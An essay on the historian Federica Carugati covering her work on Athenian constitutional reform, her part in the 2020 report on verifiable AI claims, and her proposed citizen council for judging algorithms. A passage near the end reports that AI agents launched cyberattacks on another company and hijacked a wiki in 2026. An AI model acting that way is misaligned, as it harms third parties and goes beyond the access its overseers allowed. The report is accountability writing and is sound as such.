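# Federica Carugati on institutional design for trustworthy AI development

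## Who is Federica Carugati, and what does the work on Athens argue?

Federica Carugati is a historian and political economist who studies how communities make and keep their own rules, with the democracy of ancient Athens as her main case. Her writing directly on artificial intelligence is limited to a contribution to a 2020 report with dozens of authors on how AI developers can make their claims checkable, one opinion article proposing a randomly selected council of citizens to judge algorithms, and a few pages of a short book. The opinion article relies on the example of Athens, so it matters whether her historical work is sound.

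Carugati took a BA and an MA in philosophy at the University of Bologna, then a joint PhD and MA in classics and political science at Stanford. From 2015 to 2018 she was associate director of the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, where she also held a visiting post in political science and law. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded the workshop, a research centre best known for its work on how communities manage shared resources.

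In 2018 she became a program director at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford. Her projects there included one on the future of work and one on the ethics and governance of AI, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's profile *Federica Carugati*. She moved to King's College London in 2020, and its staff page *Federica Carugati* lists her as Senior Lecturer in History and Political Economy.

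In this field, an institution is a set of rules, together with the bodies that apply them, that shapes what people can expect of one another. A court is an institution, and so is a custom of voting by show of hands if people rely on it. Carugati uses "constitution" more loosely than most lawyers do, to mean the basic rules and shared commitments that determine how a community makes and limits its decisions, whether or not they are written in one document. Athens had no such document, but Carugati (2019) argues in *Creating a Constitution* that the city acquired a constitution in this sense at the end of the fifth century BCE, and that this led to stability and economic growth.

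### The crisis of 413 to 403 BCE

Fifth-century Athens governed itself through an Assembly open to every citizen, where 6,000 to 8,000 men at a time listened to speeches and voted. A Council of Five Hundred, picked by lot, prepared the agenda. Large panels of lay jurors, also picked by lot, heard lawsuits. For about the first hundred years of the democracy, nobody could appeal a vote of the Assembly.

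In 413 Athens lost most of its navy and a large army in a failed attempt to conquer Sicily, and money ran short. The general Alcibiades, who had defected to Sparta, said he could bring Persian funds to Athens if the city gave up democracy, and a group of oligarchic sympathisers began assassinating democratic politicians. In 411 an Assembly meeting outside the city, with the upper classes over-represented, handed power to a body of four hundred men. That regime lasted about four months, and a broader oligarchy, the Five Thousand, lasted a few more. Democracy returned in 410 and survived until Sparta won the war in 404. It was then replaced by a Spartan-backed junta known as the Thirty, who ruled by decree and paid for their Spartan garrison by killing wealthy residents and taking their property. The democrats regained control in 403 after a civil war.

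In *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413-403 BCE)*, Carugati and Ober (2023) ask why a rich democracy, nearly a century old, voted itself out of existence. They accept that military defeat and an organised opposition mattered, but point out that Athens had endured both before. They argue that the deeper cause was the design of the Assembly, which could not credibly commit itself to anything. No other body could check its legislation, nobody kept systematic records of its decisions, and no rule settled which of two conflicting decisions prevailed. A simple majority could reverse a promise made the day before. The rich bore most of the cost of the war, and after the defeat in Sicily they could not know how much more the Assembly would take from them.

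The chapter gives two episodes as symptoms. In 427 the Assembly ordered the killing of all the adult men of Mytilene, a rebellious ally. It reversed the order the next day, and the ship carrying the reversal arrived just in time. In 406, after the sea battle of Arginusae, the Assembly condemned the victorious generals to death without trial for failing to rescue survivors. One citizen tried to challenge that motion as unlawful but withdrew when others threatened him with the same treatment.

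Harris (2022), a historian of Athenian law, rejects this diagnosis in *Law and Economic Growth in Ancient Athens*, a long and hostile review of the book. He asks whether fifth-century Athenians perjured themselves in every treaty they swore, and notes that some of their decrees contained clauses meant to make repeal difficult. He does not see how a failure to make commitments produced the disaster in Sicily or the final naval defeat. He thinks the only evidence that Athenians could not enforce their own laws before 403 is the trial of the generals, which he calls clearly unusual. Carawan, in *The Trial of the Arginousai Generals and the Dawn of «Judicial Review»*, observes that it is hard to say which law the Assembly broke in that trial, since no statute expressly guaranteed a jury trial, and that the generals did get to speak and call witnesses.

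Part of this criticism can be answered, because the 2023 chapter uses the missing limits on the Assembly to explain why people stopped trusting the democracy after a defeat, not to explain the defeat itself. Harris is more convincing in saying that the contrast between a lawless fifth century and a lawful fourth is too sharp. The public action against unlawful proposals, the *graphe paranomon*, already existed by about 415. Carugati and Ober call it futile in this period, but the men preparing the coup of 411 had it suspended before they put their plan to the vote, which suggests they thought it might obstruct them.

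### The settlement

During the crisis, all sides claimed to be restoring the *patrios politeia*, the constitution of the fathers. In *Institutional Change and the Roots of the Athenian Rule of Law*, Carugati interprets the slogan as a growing commitment to the laws of the city. Democrats and oligarchs still disagreed about what a good society looked like, but she argues that they came to share a procedure for making rules and an obligation to respect the laws, above all those protecting a citizen's person, property and dignity. The evidence for this debate is thin, and Harris notes that Carugati concedes this in the book.

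The reforms that followed gave the agreement some machinery:

- An amnesty barred prosecutions of citizens who had collaborated with the oligarchs.
- Between 410 and 399 the Athenians collected and republished their existing laws.
- They separated laws (*nomoi*), which were general and permanent, from decrees (*psephismata*), which dealt with a particular person or matter or ran for a limited time. A decree could not contradict a law.
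- The Assembly kept the power to pass decrees. New laws had to go through a separate procedure before lawmakers called *nomothetai*, whom only the Assembly could convene.
- Any citizen could still prosecute the proposer of an unlawful decree, and there was now a settled body of law to measure the decree against.

Carugati calls the result self-enforcing. No outside power could hold the parties to the bargain, so each had to gain from keeping it. The poor kept their democracy, and the rich got some assurance that a temporary majority would not take their property.

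The argument is weak on the *nomothetai*. It treats them as a second legislative body that checked the Assembly, but Harris says scholars have now settled that they were the Assembly in a special session. If so, the check was a slower procedure carried out by the same people, with more steps and more time to reconsider. That could still make the law more stable, but it is a weaker check than a separate chamber. Harris also faults the book's reading of the amnesty. Carugati followed a scholar who denied that it was a promise not to revive past wrongs, and so left out the *paragraphe*, a plea by which a defendant could block a prosecution that violated the amnesty. The omission is odd because the plea would have helped her case, as a very clear example of a commitment with a means of enforcement.

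Athens had a constitution by Carugati's definition, which requires only shared rules about making rules. One can fairly object that the word leads modern readers to expect founders and a supreme text, and that Greek of the period had no obvious term for "legality" in the abstract. The ancient historian Mirko Canevaro gives the best reply in *Athenian Constitutionalism*. He grants that there was no separate written constitution, but finds that Athenians debated new legislation by treating the existing laws as a coherent whole, "as though there were a constitution", and that they enforced arguments of that kind.

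### Ctesiphon's decree

The best-known prosecution of this kind shows how the system worked without professional judges. In 336 BCE a politician named Ctesiphon proposed that the city award the orator Demosthenes a gold crown for his public services. Aeschines, a rival of Demosthenes, brought a *graphe paranomon* against Ctesiphon, and the suit alone blocked the award.

Aeschines made three charges against Ctesiphon's decree. The law forbade false statements in public records, and he said the decree's praise of Demosthenes was false. The law forbade crowning an official who had not yet passed his audit, and Demosthenes held two offices. The law also specified where the city should proclaim such honours, and Ctesiphon had named the wrong place, the theatre. An indictment in the surviving text of *On the Crown*, Demosthenes' defence speech, gives the fine demanded as fifty talents, or 300,000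 drachmas, but it was inserted later and the figure may be invented.

The case did not reach court until 330, and nobody fully understands why. According to *Aischines' Liability in the Crown Case*, the proposal lapsed after a year and someone revived it in the same words. Harris (2019), in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases against Illegal Decrees*, argues from a law quoted in another speech that the proposal had never expired.

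The court had no judge in the modern sense. Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren describe the procedure in *Making direct democracy work* (2018). Each year 6,000 citizens over thirty entered the jury pool by lot. On the morning of a trial, a second lottery picked that day's jurors from those who turned up, and a third assigned them to courts, so that nobody could know in advance whom to bribe. A case of this type needed at least 501 jurors. They heard both sides and voted by secret ballot the same day, without deliberating.

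Ctesiphon won. Aeschines, his accuser, got less than a fifth of the votes, so he was fined 1,000 drachmas, well over a year's wages for most workers. On Harris's reading, he also lost the right to bring any public case again. He then left for Rhodes.

The rule constrained both men. Ctesiphon had to defend his motion before hundreds of strangers, and the case delayed the honour by six years. Aeschines was free to bring the challenge but was heavily punished because he persuaded almost nobody. In a court of 501 jurors, an accuser needed 101 votes to escape punishment.

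The case also illustrates sceptics' worries, because it was a fight between political enemies and the legal points, including one about where to hold a ceremony, were partly a pretext. Lyttkens and colleagues know of 35 such cases between 403 and 322, and most of the activity concerned honours rather than weighty policy. They suggest that the trials worked as a kind of opinion poll, showing politicians how much support each of them had. Some politicians were constantly prosecuted. Kucharski, in *Hyperides and Aristophon*, recounts the anecdote that a politician named Aristophon was acquitted of this charge seventy-five times. That is more than twice the number of cases modern scholars can identify, so either the anecdote is exaggerated or most of the records are lost.

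In *Judicial Review by the People Themselves*, Carugati, Calvert and Weingast (2023) name unpredictability and partisanship as the two dangers of letting ordinary citizens review legislation. Using a formal model and historical sources, they argue that litigants' incentives and a broad consensus on the value of constitutional democracy kept both dangers in check in Athens. They call this consensus necessary, so a city without it could copy the courts and not get the same result.

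### From rules to growth

The evidence that the reforms stabilized Athens is that its democracy lasted about eighty years after 403. Carugati and Ober note that in that time Athens lost a war against its own allies (357–355) and a decisive battle against Macedon (338), and that some of its cleverest residents, including Plato, wrote against democracy. The conditions that had set off the collapse of 411 were present again, but the democracy survived until Macedon ended it in 322. The obvious alternative explanation is that the Thirty had made oligarchy repulsive for two generations. Carugati and Ober themselves stress how badly the oligarchs governed, and evidence from a single city is not enough to separate the effect of the reforms from the effect of that memory.

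Growth is harder to explain, but the book proposes a link through the courts. Jurors can be ordered by how far they would like a policy to go. A litigant needs a majority, so both sides have reason to move towards the position of the juror in the middle. A politician who expects a challenge will therefore propose something that juror can accept. If this is right, the courts let Athens try new policies while screening out those that would have reopened the conflict between rich and poor. The book illustrates this with an invented lawsuit over a proposal to let resident foreigners own land.

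Harris objects to nearly every part of this. Athens already made such grants by decree, under an existing law, so the imaginary case could never have come to court. Jurors swore to judge by the laws, and the model leaves the oath out. Policy belonged to the Council and Assembly, and Demosthenes called it shameless to argue policy in a trial of this sort. On that last point other scholars side with Carugati, at least in part: Lyttkens and colleagues, following the historian Mogens Hansen, hold that during the fourth century the charge of illegality widened until it covered decrees that were merely undesirable. If jurors were in fact voting on whether a decree was a good idea, a model of their preferences is a reasonable tool. If they were voting on whether it broke a law, it is the wrong one. (Demosthenes' complaint cuts both ways, since nobody calls a practice shameless unless people are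 doing it.)

As evidence of growth, the book describes how fourth-century Athens found revenue without an empire and without demanding much more from the rich. The city worked its silver mines more intensively and developed its port, Piraeus. It appointed officials to test coins, honoured useful foreigners, and gave foreigners, and even some slaves, more access to its courts and markets. Public revenues rose after about 350 BCE, though Carugati admits that the sources make it very hard to measure how much any one policy contributed. To assess the effect of the constitution, she compares Athens with Syracuse and with Rome in the first century BCE, both of which suffered civil conflict. She then estimates that Athens would have done about 60 per cent as well under an oligarchy.

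That number deserves little weight because it rests on the assumption that oligarchs would have neglected the port, which Carugati infers from the conduct of the Thirty and the opinions of a few anti-democratic writers. Harris calls this guesswork and points out that oligarchic Corinth and Aegina developed their harbours well. He also says the economic chapter omits property records, the law of secured loans, the specialisation of labour, and the general rise of trade in the eastern Mediterranean, which would have made Athens richer under almost any government. More broadly, he objects to the theory behind the book, a well-known argument by the economic historian Douglass North and Barry Weingast that England prospered after 1688 because Parliament secured property rights. Harris cites early modern Poland and Württemberg among the counter-examples.

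Economists have been more sympathetic to Carugati's argument. Fleck and Hanssen's *Engineering the Rule of Law in Ancient Athens* (2019) also treats the city as perhaps the first state under the rule of law. An earlier version of the paper dates the change as Carugati does, placing the rule of law in the fourth century but not the fifth. This supports her chronology against Harris, though not quite independently, since Hanssen endorsed her book. Their causal explanation also differs from hers. In their model, how a society makes its wealth determines whether committing to stable law is worthwhile, so the economy shapes the law at least as much as the reverse.

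The book is meant for people writing constitutions now, and its modern example is Myanmar's 2008 constitution. Carugati draws three conditions for success from Athens: a consensus on values that can hold support over the long term, self-enforcing institutions that reflect those values, and ways of making policy that bring in new groups, where this helps growth, without upsetting the political order. The order of these conditions matters, since Athens built its institutions after reaching a consensus on legality, which took a decade of upheaval and two bouts of oligarchy. The book is less useful to a country that is drafting a constitution without such a consensus.

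### Law without police, and for whom

"Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens", a 2015 article in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*, is about law enforcement. Carugati wrote it with Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who also later co-wrote the 2020 AI report. Athens had about 250,000 inhabitants, too many for everyone to know everyone, but it had no public prosecutors, expert judges or organised police force. According to most theories of the state, a society of this size needs a strong central enforcer.

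The authors answer, in a summary on OUPblog, that ordinary people enforced the rules, and that two conditions made this possible. People had to know what counted as a violation and that others knew it too, because a man who confronts a wrongdoer wants to be confident that his neighbours will back him. They also had to gain enough from the rules to make the effort worthwhile. Mass participation in lawmaking and in the courts helped meet both conditions. Based on this, the authors recommend that countries with failed central institutions involve ordinary people, make the rules common knowledge, ensure that everyone who enforces the rules benefits from them, and keep new rules close to existing norms until people have accepted them.

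They acknowledge several difficulties. Existing norms may violate human rights, such as women's equality. Participation takes time that very poor people may not have. Private enforcement is also more dangerous when people have automatic weapons than when they have spears and clubs. Harris's review of the book suggests that Athens was less decentralised than this picture implies. He names boards of officials, passed over by Carugati, who policed the markets, the streets, the grain trade, and weights and measures. Those officials could have worked alongside private prosecution, but Carugati's book gives little sense of how many there were.

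The most serious limit of the Athenian case is that only free, native, adult men were citizens. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not vote or sit on juries, and Carugati and Ober say that any legal protection for slaves and foreigners depended on the goodwill of citizens. In 403, non-citizens had fought alongside the democrats to bring down the Thirty, but a proposal to reward them with citizenship failed in the same settlement that produced the amnesty and the new laws. Athens later opened some of its courts and markets to outsiders because it wanted their trade. The advice to spread the benefits of the rules among everyone who enforces them also leaves out people who live under the rules but don't enforce them, and in Athens they were the majority.

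## What did the 2020 report on trustworthy AI propose, and what was Carugati's part?

By 2019 more than eighty organisations had published ethical principles for AI, promising among other things that their systems would be safe, fair and respectful of privacy. Outsiders had little way to tell whether they kept these promises, and critics began to speak of "ethics washing". In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) ask how outsiders could check. They compare AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, technology and institutions around flying, not its publicity about safety.

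The report grew out of a workshop that some of the authors held in San Francisco in April 2019, attended by 35 people from universities, companies and civil society groups. The participants started from trust in AI development as a whole, but the authors later narrowed the subject to the *verifiable claim*, partly because outside reviewers pressed them to. They define this as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments, which is a lower standard than proof. The report's sample claims vary in how testable they are. An auditor could test a promise to follow published rules on data use, if the rules are specific, but a promise to act in line with society's interests is too vague for anyone to say what would refute it.

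The authors also consider competition between developers. A company that spends money on safety is at a disadvantage if its rivals can make the same claims without doing the work. Companies face less pressure to cut corners if everyone's claims can be checked.

### The institutional mechanisms

The report recommends ten mechanisms, meaning practices or tools that produce evidence about how a developer behaves. Four are institutional, three involve software and three involve hardware.

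In a third-party audit, an independent body gets privileged access to material that a developer may have good reasons to keep private, such as trade secrets, personal data or details that would help someone misuse a system. The auditor then reports whether the developer's claims are accurate. It could examine where the training data came from, how the developer tested a system for safety, or whether a search engine's results show a harmful bias. In 2020 there were no established techniques for auditing AI, so the authors suggest borrowing a method from aviation and nuclear power. Engineers in those industries state a claim about a system, list the evidence, and write out the argument that connects the two, so a regulator can see which step is weak.

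A red team is a group that attacks its own organisation's systems, or a client's, to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The team usually works inside the company, so outsiders can check little of what it does. Its existence offers them some reassurance only if it follows effective methods and the company can show that it does. The authors therefore want red-team specialists from different organisations to form a professional community that would publish good practice and spread the cost for smaller developers. They warn that competitors will not want to reveal proprietary information, and that specialists who share methods may also miss the same weaknesses.

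Bounties pay outsiders to look for faults. Software companies already reward people who report security holes, and the authors propose extending this to bias and safety. Researchers had by then found racial bias in an algorithm that affected the care of millions of patients, though they had no formal channel for such work. A bounty lets anyone with the skill test a developer's claim directly. If nobody finds a fault, it may be because the system is sound or because too few people looked. The authors also point out that many AI faults have no ready fix. They think a developer should sometimes pay for a report anyway, because users benefit from accurate documentation of what a system gets wrong. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) reports that Twitter offered bounties in July 2021 for finding biases in its image-cropping algorithm.

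The last institutional mechanism is sharing incidents, which are cases where an AI system behaves in an unexpected or undesired way that causes harm or could have done so. Outsiders who know what has gone wrong elsewhere can ask a developer better questions. But companies are discouraged from publishing incidents because they alone bear the embarrassment when others learn from their mistakes. The report proposes that a neutral third party collect incident reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. It acknowledges that sharing shows only that a company admits to some incidents, and that other mechanisms would be needed to show that the list is complete.

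Competition law also requires rival laboratories to be careful about what they tell one another, because American courts have refused to accept safety as a defence for agreements that restrict competition. This is another argument for an independent auditor, who can inspect several companies without giving them access to each other's information.

### Software and hardware

An audit trail is a log of the steps in building and running a system. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would let an investigator reconstruct what led to an accident. Audit trails are needed more now that AI systems act as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information such as activity logs and share it with investigators on request.

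Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs. With good methods, an outsider could find, for instance, that a model identifies wolves by the snow in the background and will therefore fail on other snowy pictures. The authors warn that a clear explanation can still misdescribe the model, which would encourage unwarranted trust.

Privacy-preserving machine learning covers several techniques for training models without exposing personal data. One of them, differential privacy, adds a controlled amount of random noise. The authors illustrate it with a survey in which each person secretly flips a coin. Half of them, on average, then answer honestly, and the others flip again and let the coin choose their answer. The surveyor can't be sure that any one "yes" is true, but can still estimate the total. If 35 per cent say yes, about 25 points of that come from chance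 and the other 10 from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 20 per cent. A developer who uses the technique can state a mathematical limit on what a model reveals about any one person, and an expert can check it, though non-experts may have a different idea of privacy in mind.

The hardware proposals start with secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a computer that protect data even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. Combined with a cryptographic signature showing which program is running, an enclave could let a customer confirm that a company handles data as it claims. Most specialised AI chips lacked enclaves in 2020. The authors also want at least one laboratory to measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail. An auditor with these figures might notice that a company owns far more computing power than its declared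 projects use, and ask how the rest is used. Finally, they want governments to buy computing time for academics, who otherwise cannot rerun industry's large experiments to check the published results.

### From a promise to a test

One of the questions in the report comes from a user who wants to run sensitive documents through a new translation system. If the company behind it promised to "take privacy seriously", no evidence could refute that promise. But an auditor could test a more specific claim, such as this invented one: "Since 1 January we have not trained any model on customers' documents, and we delete every document, including backups, within thirty days."

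| What the auditor tests | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| No customer document went into training | Records of where each training dataset came from | The developer |
| Those records cover every model trained since January | Logs of computing use, compared with the declared training runs | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Documents are gone after thirty days | Deletion logs, and a search of storage and backups | The developer and its cloud provider |
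| New models do not reproduce customers' text | Attempts to extract odd sentences that the auditor submitted earlier through an ordinary account | The auditor |

The second test matters because the first is worthless if the company trained a model without recording it. In the fourth, the claim is almost certainly false if a new model recites one of the planted sentences, but a failure to recite them is only weak evidence that the claim is true, because models do not memorise everything they see. The fourth is also the only test the auditor can run without the company's records. The others depend on how much access the company and its cloud provider allow.

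A company could also pass all four tests and still give documents to a subcontractor, which the claim does not cover. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that narrow claims are easier to verify, while the public mostly cares about broad ones, such as whether a system is safe.

### Carugati's part

Carugati is listed twenty-third among the report's 59 authors. The first five contributed equally and are responsible for it, and the rest are listed roughly in order of contribution. Her listed affiliation is the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences.

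Carugati is not listed as a participant in the 2019 workshop. She may have joined later, when the lead authors looked for contributors whose expertise complemented that of the workshop group. Specialists drafted the subsections in their fields but did not sign them, and the authors' description of the process does not connect her with any particular one. Authors had to contribute substantive ideas or work, which could mean writing, research or review for a single section. According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author does not imply endorsement of the whole report, except for the five lead authors.

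Carugati contributed something of substance to the 2020 report, but there is no basis for crediting her with any particular idea in it. The institutional proposals recall her account of Athens, in which the fifth-century Assembly has much the same trouble with commitments as a company whose principles nobody can enforce. But the same concern runs through the work of Gillian Hadfield, her co-author on Athenian law enforcement, who attended the workshop and is sixth in the list of authors, so the resemblance cannot show who wrote what. Carugati was not among the twelve report authors who published the shorter, updated version in *Science* in 2021.

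### Who appoints the auditors, and who pays them?

The first of the ten recommendations is that a coalition set up a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. The authors had not settled the matter themselves, and they describe four possible arrangements:

- an independent body with government backing and the power to impose sanctions
- several agencies within a government
- one or more private expert organisations
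- the developer's own staff, who would publish some of their results

These options differ greatly in how free the auditor would be to report bad news. The report does not choose between them or say whether the audited companies, the large firms in the industry or taxpayers should pay. It relies to some extent on reputation, on the grounds that companies prefer credible accountants. The history of accounting is less encouraging. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

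One scheme in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* comes from Hadfield and Jack Clark, another author. In their "regulatory market", a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a certain level of safety, and private bodies compete to design and carry out the detailed oversight. The government still has to make sure that these bodies do not win business by being lenient.

The authors envisage an auditing body staffed by trained professionals, though they doubt that one licence could cover such a varied field. They give civil society the task of holding auditors to account. Carugati's proposal is for a council of randomly selected citizens instead of professionals. The authors also admit that proving a claim false may change nothing if the people harmed lack the power to force a correction, and they conclude that regulation will be necessary.

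### Auditing and incident sharing in 2025 and 2026

Miles Brundage, the report's first author, worked at OpenAI in 2020 and has since left. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says its aim is to make third-party auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he wrote with dozens of co-authors, reviews the state of auditing in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, that developers took part voluntarily, and that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, such as the evaluation group METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk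 of sabotage by its models. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. How to pay auditors is still unresolved, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. California's governor signed two more laws, on AI auditing, on 9 September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The other requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law from that date.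 OpenAI supported both laws, but a software trade association objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled. Registration partly resolves the 2020 question of who may audit, but a registered auditor can still depend on its client for income.

Incident sharing has grown mostly because of events at OpenAI. In July 2026 a group of the company's agents launched cyberattacks on Hugging Face, another AI company, and in August OpenAI and independent firms published reports on the attacks. Nolan (2026) then reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, and had confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. OpenAI replied, in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting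 such behaviour. On 16 September it published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, and the wiki case, which outsiders learned of from journalists, shows why the 2020 authors worried about completeness. They also proposed a trusted third party that would receive reports in confidence, and this has begun on a small scale. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an outside evaluator's catalogue, includes 24 incidents from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's own, and two that companies shared anonymously.

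## Why does Carugati want a council of citizens to judge algorithms?

The 2020 report called for outside auditors but did not specify what form they should take. Carugati proposed a council of randomly selected citizens in a WIRED opinion article published on 12 June 2020. The council would evaluate the algorithms that government and industry use. She reasons that an algorithm optimises for one outcome, whereas public policy usually trades one group's interests against another's. In her view, technical experts have no special authority to decide whose interests should give way, so citizens should decide.

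In an invented example, a court uses a program to decide which defendants to hold in jail before trial. Out of 1,000 defendants, 200 would commit an offence if released. The program has two possible settings.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, and would have offended | 120 | 80 |
| Detained needlessly | 180 | 70 |
| Released, and offend | 80 | 120 |

If the program were designed to make as few mistakes as possible, it would use the lenient setting, which makes 190 mistakes, while the strict setting makes 260. But this treats a needless detention and a new offence as equally bad. Anyone who thinks an offence is more than 2.75 times as bad as a needless detention should prefer the strict setting. Engineers can estimate every number in the table, but they have no technical way to decide how to weigh a defendant's freedom against a possible victim's safety.

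So Carugati is right that somebody has to make a choice that is not technical. That alone doesn't mean a random group of citizens should make it, because elected legislatures make such choices all the time. She relies on Athens to argue that citizens should.

### The Council of Five Hundred

Sortition means choosing office-holders by lot, and Carugati's model for it is the Athenian Council of Five Hundred. Each of the city's ten tribes supplied 50 citizens, who served for a year. Nobody could serve more than twice, or in two consecutive years, so the city had to keep finding new members. The guide *Athenian democratic institutions* (2026) ranks the Council second in power only to the Assembly.

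Carugati claims that this arrangement brought a broad range of people into government, pooled what they knew, and taught them how public business worked. She expects similar benefits from a council on algorithms.

The Council is not quite the right precedent, though, because it prepared business for others to decide. A body that evaluates algorithms would be more like the jury courts, which ruled on challenged decrees. The courts also chose jurors by lot, so the case for sortition still holds, but jurors voted without deliberating and probably shared less knowledge and learned less than councillors did over a year.

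Size is a bigger problem. A rough calculation, which is not Carugati's, suggests that a much smaller share of people would benefit in a large country. Over thirty years, 500 seats a year come to 15,000 terms, filled by 15,000 people if everyone serves once or 7,500 if everyone serves twice. A common estimate for fourth-century Athens is about 30,000 adult male citizens at any one time, so the Council reached the equivalent of a quarter to a half of them, though the true share is lower because new citizens kept coming of age. In the United States, which has more than 260 million adults, a council with the same rules would reach at most about one in 17,000 of them in thirty years. It would need over two million seats a year to give even a quarter of them a turn.

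Representation scales up to a large country, while mass participation and mass learning do not. Nineteen times out of twenty, a random sample of 500 comes within about 4 percentage points of the population it is drawn from, and this margin is almost the same for 30,000 people as for 260 million. If 60 per cent of Americans opposed some use of an algorithm, roughly 56 to 64 per cent of a randomly chosen council would usually oppose it too. Pooled knowledge scales less well than representation but better than participation and learning. The Athenian Council had one member for every sixty citizens, so somebody on it probably knew any given village or trade. That is much less likely with one member for every half a million adults.

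Even the claim about representation needs qualifying, because the calculation assumes that everyone picked agrees to serve. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how organisers of modern assemblies normally invite a random sample and then hold a lottery among those who accept. Typically only about 8 to 13 per cent accept, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). Organisers can correct for age and sex more easily than for how much people already care about technology or distrust it.

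In the short essay *The Past and Future of Governance*, Carugati acknowledges that it is sometimes hard to tell whether and how lessons from Athens apply today. Ancient societies, she writes, were smaller than modern states, usually more homogeneous, and did not recognise universal rights. She suggests online communities as a testing ground because large numbers of people govern themselves there without knowing one another. People also join and leave such communities, she adds, far more easily than they join or leave a state.

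### The theory behind the proposal

The council appears again in *A Moral Political Economy* (2021), which Carugati wrote with Margaret Levi, the political scientist who directed the Stanford centre where Carugati had worked. The book gives a theory of why such institutions might work and how they might come about.

Carugati and Levi start from the claim that economies reflect a moral and political choice, which people can make differently. By a "moral political economy" they mean an economy's rules together with the values and goals those rules serve. Every economy is moral in this sense, including the neoliberal one they hope to replace, which they say prioritizes freedom from interference, especially government interference in business. They think neoliberalism succeeded largely because its supporters made a set of preferences look like a description of how people naturally behave. It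 is easy to make the same mistake about the jail program, whose designers chose to count all errors equally, because the result looks like a technical fact.

Carugati and Levi next challenge the economist's model of a person who weighs only private costs and benefits. If that model were right, hardly anybody would spend weeks studying an algorithm for the sake of strangers. They cite research in psychology and economics to argue that people also want to belong to a group, to feel that their actions have an effect, and to trust others. But they think cooperation depends on institutions that sustain it. In her essay, Carugati offers the Athenians as evidence, since they spent much of their lives making decisions together and, as far as anyone can tell, enjoyed it. She notes that the city paid them, while members of online communities often work for nothing. The low acceptance rates for citizens'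 assemblies are a reason for caution, although people may decline because of work or children rather than lack of interest.

The most ambitious idea in the book is the "expanded community of fate", a group of people who see their futures as tied to those of strangers and will make sacrifices for them, even if the strangers can never reciprocate. The book's examples include the labour unions that adopted the motto "An injury to one is an injury to all". The book stresses the word "expanded" partly because the Nazis used the German term for a community of fate to mean a closed racial group.

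A citizen council would need some of this attitude whenever an algorithm harmed a minority that few of its members belonged to. There is some evidence that deliberation encourages it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* describes assemblies whose members meet over several weekends, sometimes for as long as nine months, form strong bonds, and become more inclined to treat the good of others as their own. According to the same paper, though, this change may come from conformism, in which case the members' agreement is weak evidence that they have reasoned well.

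Carugati and Levi argue that a crisis and popular protest can open the way for reform, but that lasting change also requires new ideas, capable leaders and altered structures. Frances Perkins had designs for social insurance ready when the Depression brought Franklin Roosevelt to power, and Milton Friedman had ideas ready for Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. Carugati and Levi address only the ideas. That leaves the hardest part of creating the council to others, because the companies that own the algorithms are the kind of vested interest that the two expect to resist reform.

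Frédéric Vandenberghe (2021), in *À quoi doit ressembler le monde d'après*, reviewed the book with some sympathy. He describes its ending as a thought experiment that applies the Athenian model to the present, in which citizens chosen by lot, at every scale, might allocate public budgets, draft constitutions or regulate algorithms. He considers the book's attention to power a real advance for economics. By the standards of the other social sciences, however, he finds it mainstream and positivist, and its talk of engineering institutions suggests to him a benevolent technocracy. He also thinks that it addresses enlightened American elites and never argues for moving beyond capitalism.

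The complaint about elites is accurate but less damaging than it sounds, because the successful reformers the book describes advised those in power. The charge of technocracy matters more for the council. If experts design the council, write its questions and choose its reading, they may keep much of the influence that the lottery was meant to take from them.

### Expertise

The objection that ordinary people do not understand algorithms is partly correct. The forum post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* concludes that working out what went wrong in an AI incident takes specialised knowledge that assembly members usually lack. Sharing the details with them could also be dangerous. But the post also argues that an assembly is well able to develop norms about safety and responsibility.

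This division of labour fits Carugati's argument. In the jail example, auditors would establish the numbers in the table and the council would choose between the settings. The two roles are harder to separate in practice, because experts can present a value judgement as a technical finding. For instance, someone has to decide what counts as an "offence", or whether to report needless detentions separately for each racial group.

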